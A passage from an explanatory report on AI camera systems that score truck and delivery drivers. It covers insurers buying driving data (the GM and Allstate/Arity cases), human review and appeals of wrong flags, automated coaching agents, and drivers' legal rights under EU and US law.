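Insurance creates a similar incentive. At the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied, a claim raised a customer's next premium by 10 to 50 percent. The average premium was $632 for six months, so a 20 percent increase would cost about $250 over a year. A driver who scrapes a wall and faces a $200 repair is better off paying for it herself than claiming. Jin and Vasserman describe the decision to claim for a single-car accident as "almost entirely discretionary", which is one reason they counted only liability claims, in which someone else has suffered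 a loss and will usually want payment.

A company could improve a safety bonus in the same way, by basing it on outcomes that other people record, such as police-reported crashes, and rewarding workers for reporting minor injuries and hazards. But serious outcomes are rare, so which depots earned the bonus would depend largely on luck.

### Driving data sold to insurers

Insurers can also get driving data without asking their customers to join a program. The main US cases concern private motorists, but they show what the data are worth to buyers other than the driver.

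General Motors (GM) enrolled millions of drivers in Smart Driver between 2016 and 2024, promoting it as a way to improve their driving, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). The Los Angeles County District Attorney alleges that in 2020 GM began selling the data to two brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, without adequately telling drivers. The brokers sold the information to insurers, some of which used it to set or raise prices.

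GM reportedly earned about $20 million nationwide from selling drivers' data. The states say it sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers, according to Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*. That comes to about $2 a driver. A higher insurance premium could easily cost a driver far more, so GM's revenue is a poor guide to what the sales cost its customers.

On 29 October 2026, 36 attorneys general announced that GM would pay $220 million, about 11 times what it reportedly earned. The company must get drivers' express consent before collecting or disclosing their driving and location data. It also agreed to oversee dealerships and train them not to enrol buyers without permission, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*.

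The settlement doesn't compensate drivers, and GM didn't admit liability. The Dispute Index's *GM defends driver-data sharing; consumers dispute consent* (2026) reports that Michigan's version has an effective date of 30 November and that a nationwide class action was still pending. GM argues in that case that its user terms permitted the sharing. In April 2026, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims but let the drivers' breach-of-contract claim continue, without deciding who was right.

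GM had already reached two other settlements. It agreed in May 2026 to pay $12.75 million in California. Under its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, it can't sell location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years, and for 20 years it needs customers' consent to collect or use certain vehicle data (Michigan Public, *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years*, 2026). These terms apply to GM and don't stop insurers from buying similar data elsewhere.

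Texas sued Allstate and its data company, Arity, on 13 January 2025, and drivers filed class actions within days, according to Carrier Management (2025). The drivers allege that the companies paid developers to include tracking software in phone apps such as Life360, a family location service, and Fuel Rewards, a fuel discount app. National Law Review (2026) reports the allegation that the companies used the phones' location, speed and usage to score people's driving and adjust premiums. The judge in *In re Allstate and Arity Consumer Privacy Litigation*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, summarises the alleged harm as higher premiums or refused coverage.

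One of the drivers' allegations is that the software couldn't reliably tell whether the phone's owner was driving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Narrows Privacy Case Over Driver Data Collection* (2026). If so, a person who rides the bus to work could get a bad score for the bus driver's braking.

On 3 March 2026, the judge dismissed three of the claims and let most of the case continue, including claims under wiretapping, credit-reporting and consumer-protection law. Allstate and Arity filed their answer on 24 April, and the court had not set a trial date, according to Keller Rohrback, a law firm representing the drivers. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

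Secret scoring also loses the main benefit that Jin and Vasserman found, the safer driving that accounted for 64 percent of the gain in the voluntary program. An insurer that buys driving data without its customers' knowledge can still sort them by risk, but people can't drive more carefully to improve a score they don't know about. GM's customers may have improved their driving because of Smart Driver's feedback, but they could hardly have responded to an insurance price that they didn't know depended on their driving data.

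### Documented and inferred incentives

Contracts, prices and settlements show what buyers paid for, but not why they wanted it or how drivers and companies responded. Each inference below is plausible, and each would need different evidence.

| Documented | Inferred | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| A car insurer gave discounts for joining and for good scores, and claims fell during monitoring | A fleet's drivers would respond in the same way to a discount for their employer | Claims per mile at fleets whose insurers introduce such discounts at different times |
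| Sentry gives fleets a nominal discount for sharing data | Sentry gains more from sorting fleets and advising them than from the discount's effect on driving | The claims of fleets before and after they share data, compared with fleets that don't |
| Amazon pays carriers for collision-free miles with cameras and alerts on | Amazon also wants footage to defend itself after crashes | Records of how often Amazon requests footage and what it uses it for |
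| One carrier gave half of its bonus to the drivers with the highest scores | Its drivers hide minor damage or injuries to protect the bonus | Repair and medical records, compared with what drivers reported |
| GM sold driving data that reached insurers | Insurers used the data mainly to raise prices | Premiums before and after each purchase, including those that fell |

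## Appeals, human review and law: who checks the scorer

A wrong flag can cost a driver a bonus or a job, so it matters who can remove it. Vendors and fleets use four checks:

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to leave | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second AI model | A sandwich mistaken for a phone | Mistakes that both models make | The vendor |
| A reviewer at the vendor | The same, plus context visible in the clip, such as a cut-in | Context outside the clip, such as an impossible schedule | The vendor, or the fleet if review is a paid extra |
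| A supervisor at the fleet | The same, plus problems with the route, load or schedule | Flags that nobody has time to watch | The fleet |
| The driver | Anything the driver remembers and can support | Flags the driver never sees or is afraid to dispute | The driver, in time and effort |

The warning in the cab comes before any of these checks, because at motorway speed there is no time to ask a person.

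### How well the checks work

The filter that LightMetrics launched in April is an example of a second model. LightMetrics (2026) reports that in early deployments it raised precision on drowsiness from 94 to 99.1 percent. At 94 percent, 60 of every 1,000 drowsiness flags are wrong. The filter could reach about 99 percent by removing 51 of those 60 and no correct ones, or by removing 55 of them along with 340 of the 940 correct flags. The company doesn't report how many correct flags the filter removes, and each of those may be for a driver who is falling asleep.

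Motive describes its human review in two incompatible ways. On an undated page, Motive states that more than 400 staff watch every safety video, at no extra cost to customers. Motive's *Driver Safety* (2026), a product brief from August, instead describes a cloud model that scores its confidence in each event and sends the high-confidence ones straight to the fleet's managers. Staff see only the low-confidence ones, and customers can opt out of human review.

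No sorting system can guarantee the brief's promise that drivers are "never punished for false positives". Suppose 100 of 1,000 flags are wrong. The model rates 800 flags as high confidence, including 16 of the wrong ones, and these go to managers without review. Reviewers check the rest and catch nine in ten of the other 84 wrong flags. About 24 wrong flags still reach managers, 16 of them unreviewed. If the model misreads one driver's seat belt with high confidence, for instance because of how it sits on her body, human review may never help her.

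Reviewers also have little time per clip. Motive reports that about 400 full-time annotators process tens of millions of events a year. If each works 1,800 hours and they share 30 million events, they have about 86 seconds for each one. That is enough to see that a driver is eating in a ten-second clip, but it leaves little time for a hard case. Motive's job advert *Data Annotator* offers the work remotely in Pakistan. Reviewers there can see another vehicle cutting in, but they can't ask the driver or dispatcher what else was happening.

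Samsara's optional review service has clearer rules about context. It tells reviewers to discard a close-following flag if another vehicle cut in or the camera was badly calibrated. Flags for phone use go to the fleet without this review, so a manager has to catch any mistakes. Reviewers can also add faults. For example, they may label a clip saved for hard acceleration as showing smoking, eating or a late reaction to brake lights.

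Reviewers who see only flagged clips can find extra faults in them, but they can't find a phone in video that the camera never flagged. The Auburn University Transportation Research Institute lists this as a limitation of its research on drivers' phone use, in which people checked only images that an AI model had captured. A vendor could look for missed events by having reviewers watch random unflagged clips. If drivers use a phone in 1 percent of moments and the camera catches 80 percent of those, reviewers would have to watch about 500 unflagged clips to find one phone.

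Human review can still reduce misses indirectly, because it lets a vendor make the detector more sensitive. Motive, for example, considers over 100 possible collisions for every real one, and its staff discard the false ones, which would otherwise reach managers as crash reports.

A supervisor often knows things that the vendor's reviewer doesn't. According to Motive's *Dismiss a Safety Event*, managers can remove a flag that is "not coachable" as well as one that is wrong, so they can correct for a bad merge or an unrealistic schedule. But a fleet that earns money from high scores also has a reason to dismiss correct flags. Dismissing a flag also may not prevent the next one. Samsara warns that repeated dismissals of one type of event don't immediately change how the camera behaves, though it uses the feedback to improve its software over time.

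How much a driver's objection counts depends on the employer and the vendor. Netradyne's "Driver Dispute" feature notifies the safety manager when a driver contests an alert, according to Work Truck. Synovia, another vendor, lets drivers challenge only certain events, and only if the employer has switched the feature on. A supervisor then decides. At the camera vendor 3rd Eye, the vendor's own support staff have a guide for handling disputes, and they either change the event or uphold the original reviewer's decision.

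Delay makes it harder for drivers to object. *Driver alerting and feedback*, a patent document, points out that drivers who review alerts at the end of a shift or week may have forgotten the events, and proposes letting them mark a false positive almost immediately. Even a good appeals process would mostly correct errors that hurt the driver's score, since a driver has no reason to report a phone call that the camera missed. In practice, many wrong flags may stand, as Amazon's delivery drivers complained.

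No one seems to have independently tested any of these checks. Motive cites a 2026 paper that it sponsored from the research firm IDC, in which six customers reported an average 95 percent fall in at-fault collisions. Those customers also had cameras, alerts and coaching, so we can't tell from the figure what the review added. A better test would give reviewers a mix of flagged and unflagged clips with known answers and count the errors they removed, missed and introduced.

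### Automating what follows a flag

In 2026 several vendors began to automate the work that managers do after a system flags a driver. Netradyne (2026) launched two software agents on 16 June. The coaching agent picks the drivers who need attention, based on goals the manager sets, and prepares each session with the driver's history, main alerts and an improvement plan. After a collision, the incident response agent assembles the video, crash reconstruction and driver history and sends them to the right people. Netradyne planned to add agents for rewards and reporting by the end of September.

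The announcement lists coaching sessions among the things that "run automatically", but Akkarachittor (2026), Netradyne's product chief, writes in *Next-Generation Platform for Fleet Safety and Operations* that managers set the policies and still hold the coaching conversations. In August, the company added a connection to general AI tools such as Claude and ChatGPT. One example request in Mostashari (2026), *Netradyne Intelligence, Expanded*, is to rank the highest-risk drivers every Monday and build their coaching assignments.

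Other vendors have automated the coaching itself. Motive's AI Coach sends drivers a video presented by an avatar that can copy their manager's face and voice. Fleet Maintenance's *Motive leverages automation to reduce manual workloads* reports that these sessions start with little or no manager involvement. *Next-gen fleet safety* (Milgramm, 2025) explains that Samsara sorts events by risk: low-risk events trigger a warning in the cab, medium-risk events go to the driver for self-review, and only high-risk events go to a manager.

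Geotab (2026) argues that managers no longer need to check each coaching session because its detection is up to 99 percent accurate, a figure from a 90-day pilot with one fleet. If that means 99 percent precision, a fleet of 500 drivers who each get four flags a week would still see about 20 false flags a week, or roughly 1,000 a year, each leading to coaching for something the driver hadn't done. That may be tolerable if the only consequence is a short video. But Geotab also lets fleets escalate repeat behaviour automatically, and a camera that keeps misreading the same driver will make that driver look like a repeat offender.

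Software can also record how a driver responds to an alert. *Netradyne*, a help page for a separate dispatching product, describes an "AI Dispatcher" that phones drivers about Netradyne alerts and logs whether they acknowledged them. A driver who says "yes" to end the call may later find it harder to dispute the alert. In October 2026, Motive launched agents that can also contact drivers, according to FleetOwner's *Motive launches Agents to prevent fleet safety risks and downtime* (2026).

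In these products, people still set the goals and escalation rules, decide disputed flags and talk to the drivers the system refers to them. The software can now choose whom to coach, prepare the session and deliver routine feedback without a person. Each company sets its own policy on pay and discipline, and can easily tie a bonus to a score with a fixed rule. The field trials don't show whether automated coaching works as well as coaching by a supervisor, because the coaches in those trials were people.

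### What drivers can demand in the EU

The EU's AI Act treats AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk. Vendors will have to manage each system's risks, document how it works, state how accurate it is, and design it so that a person can oversee it. Employers will have to tell workers about the system and assign a competent person to oversee it.

These rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but on 24 July the EU published an amendment that postponed them, Cooley reports. The new date for systems that evaluate workers is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on classification rules that the EU has postponed, so a driver probably can't use it before December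 2027.

The Act may never cover some scores, because its definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. That exclusion could apply to a score that adds up hard brakes from an accelerometer, but a score that relies on a camera to recognise phones would be much harder to exclude.

Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer can't otherwise use AI to infer from a driver's face or voice that the driver is angry or bored. The ban doesn't cover cameras that detect tiredness, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state rather than an emotion and gives systems that detect tired drivers as an example. A vendor that wanted to score "aggression" from facial expressions would have to rely on the safety exception.

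For now, drivers' main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Drivers can ask for the data a company holds about them and have factual errors corrected. If a company uses software alone to make a decision that seriously affects a driver, the driver can generally demand an explanation, have a person reconsider the decision, and contest it.

The Platform Work Directive adds more specific rights for people who work through apps, such as ride-hailing drivers and food couriers. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive:

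- The platform must disclose the main factors in its automated decisions and their relative importance.
- A person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.
- A worker can ask for a review of such a decision and must get a reasoned reply within two weeks.
- If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

The EU's Platform Work Directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Most hauliers and their employees fall outside the directive, because a company doesn't become a platform just by putting cameras in its trucks. A driver also can't usually enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the rights it grants may be of little use in a country that missed the deadline for writing it into national law.

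### The Uber and Ola rulings

Companies could easily avoid the GDPR's protection against purely automated decisions if they only needed an employee to approve whatever the software recommends. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this problem on 4 April 2023, in three cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in the UK, but the companies' European operations were based in the Netherlands.

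In one case, Uber closed drivers' accounts after its systems found signs of fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the evidence, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown the review was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The drivers could therefore use their rights against automated decisions.

In the other two cases, which were about access, the court ordered Uber to explain how it used drivers' data to set fares and allocate rides, and Ola to explain how it used earnings profiles and a "fraud probability score". The fraud score is much closer to a safety score. Both companies had argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or help people cheat, but the court found that this didn't justify withholding the explanations.

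The rulings give drivers a right to contest a flag only if its consequences are serious enough. Dismissal would qualify, losing a large bonus might, and a coaching video probably wouldn't. The rulings also suggest that an employer can't rely on a reviewer who approves clips without the time, information or authority to reach a different conclusion.

Two later judgments by the EU's Court of Justice, both about credit scores, could strengthen drivers' position. In December 2023, the court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the result. By the same reasoning, a driver might have rights against a camera vendor as well as an employer. In February 2025, the court ruled that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how a company used their data. A complicated formula alone isn't enough, but showing how different data would have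 changed the result may help. A driver could ask, for example, whether they would have kept a bonus with two fewer hard brakes.

### What drivers can demand in the US

No federal law gives American drivers a general right to see or challenge a safety score. State laws on recording, biometric data and notice to workers vary, and *Fleets, cameras, and AI* (Scirica, 2026) advises carriers to adapt their policies to each state.

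The best-known suits rely on Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires a company to get written consent before it scans someone's face geometry, and lets people sue for $1,000 if the violation was negligent or $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. In *Karling v. Samsara*, a truck driver alleged that Samsara's camera had scanned his face to identify him without valid consent. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2022. Lytx settled a similar class action.

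At $1,000 per driver, a suit like this covering 500 drivers would be worth $500,000. But a claim under this law depends on whether the driver signed a consent form, regardless of whether the flags were right.

Other laws deal more directly with automated management:

- Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and dismissal.
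- Since January 2025, Seattle has required food-delivery apps and similar companies to have a person review the evidence before closing a worker's account, and to let the worker challenge the decision.
- From 1 January 2027, larger businesses in California must give workers notice and, on request, an explanation when they use automated technology for significant decisions about pay, work assignments or dismissal. Workers can also opt out, with exceptions, one of which applies if they can appeal to a person with the power to overturn the decision.

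California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. An employer can avoid them if a manager understands the score, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently. Such a review would be an improvement for many drivers, but it would leave them without a legal right to the explanation.

Federal credit-reporting law might also let workers see and dispute their scores. In October 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in guidance that the law covers some scores that outside companies supply to employers, but it withdrew the guidance in May 2025. The law didn't change, so a court could still reach the same conclusion, though a vendor would probably argue that it only processes the employer's own data.

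### Contesting the weights

Suppose a driver's route runs through a bad merge. The system records 40 hard brakes in a month, and the limit for a bonus is 20. The driver appeals and gets two wrong flags removed. The other 38 hard brakes did happen, so no further appeal about the facts will help. The driver's real complaint is that the score treats hard braking at that merge as evidence of bad driving.

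European law comes closest to addressing this complaint by requiring disclosure. The Platform Work Directive would require platforms to tell drivers roughly how much hard braking counts, and the GDPR may require the same for other drivers if the score largely decides the outcome. But a driver who knows the weight still can't make the company change it, and a human reviewer could conclude that the system had counted correctly and the bonus rule was clear.

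Workers may have more power when they act together. In Germany, an employer generally needs the works council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, an arbitration panel can decide. A works council could therefore make its consent conditional on adjusting scores for the route, or on keeping them out of decisions about pay. Workers' representatives have a weaker role under the Platform Work Directive, which lets them take part in evaluating the automated systems at least every two years. Platforms must also assess whether those systems endanger employees' safety or put undue pressure on them.

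The AI Act's accuracy rules might eventually require some proof that a score predicts crashes, but that depends largely on the purpose the vendor states. A vendor that says its score predicts crashes should have to show how well it does so, while one that says its score only summarises recorded events might satisfy the rules by showing that its cameras recognise phones. Vendors of worker-evaluation systems can generally assess their own compliance, and they give the detailed documents to regulators on request, not to drivers.

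In the US, discrimination law comes closest to requiring proof that a score predicts risk. If women lose jobs or bonuses because of a score at a much higher rate than men, for instance because the camera often fails to see their seat belts, the employer must show that using the score is job-related and necessary for the business. Evidence that it predicts crashes could obviously help show this. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but workers can still sue. Drivers whose only disadvantage is a bad route have no claim under discrimination law.

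Car owners have slightly more protection than people who drive for a living, because US insurers generally have to justify their pricing factors to state regulators. An employer can usually cut a driver's bonus for hard braking without showing anyone that hard braking leads to crashes.
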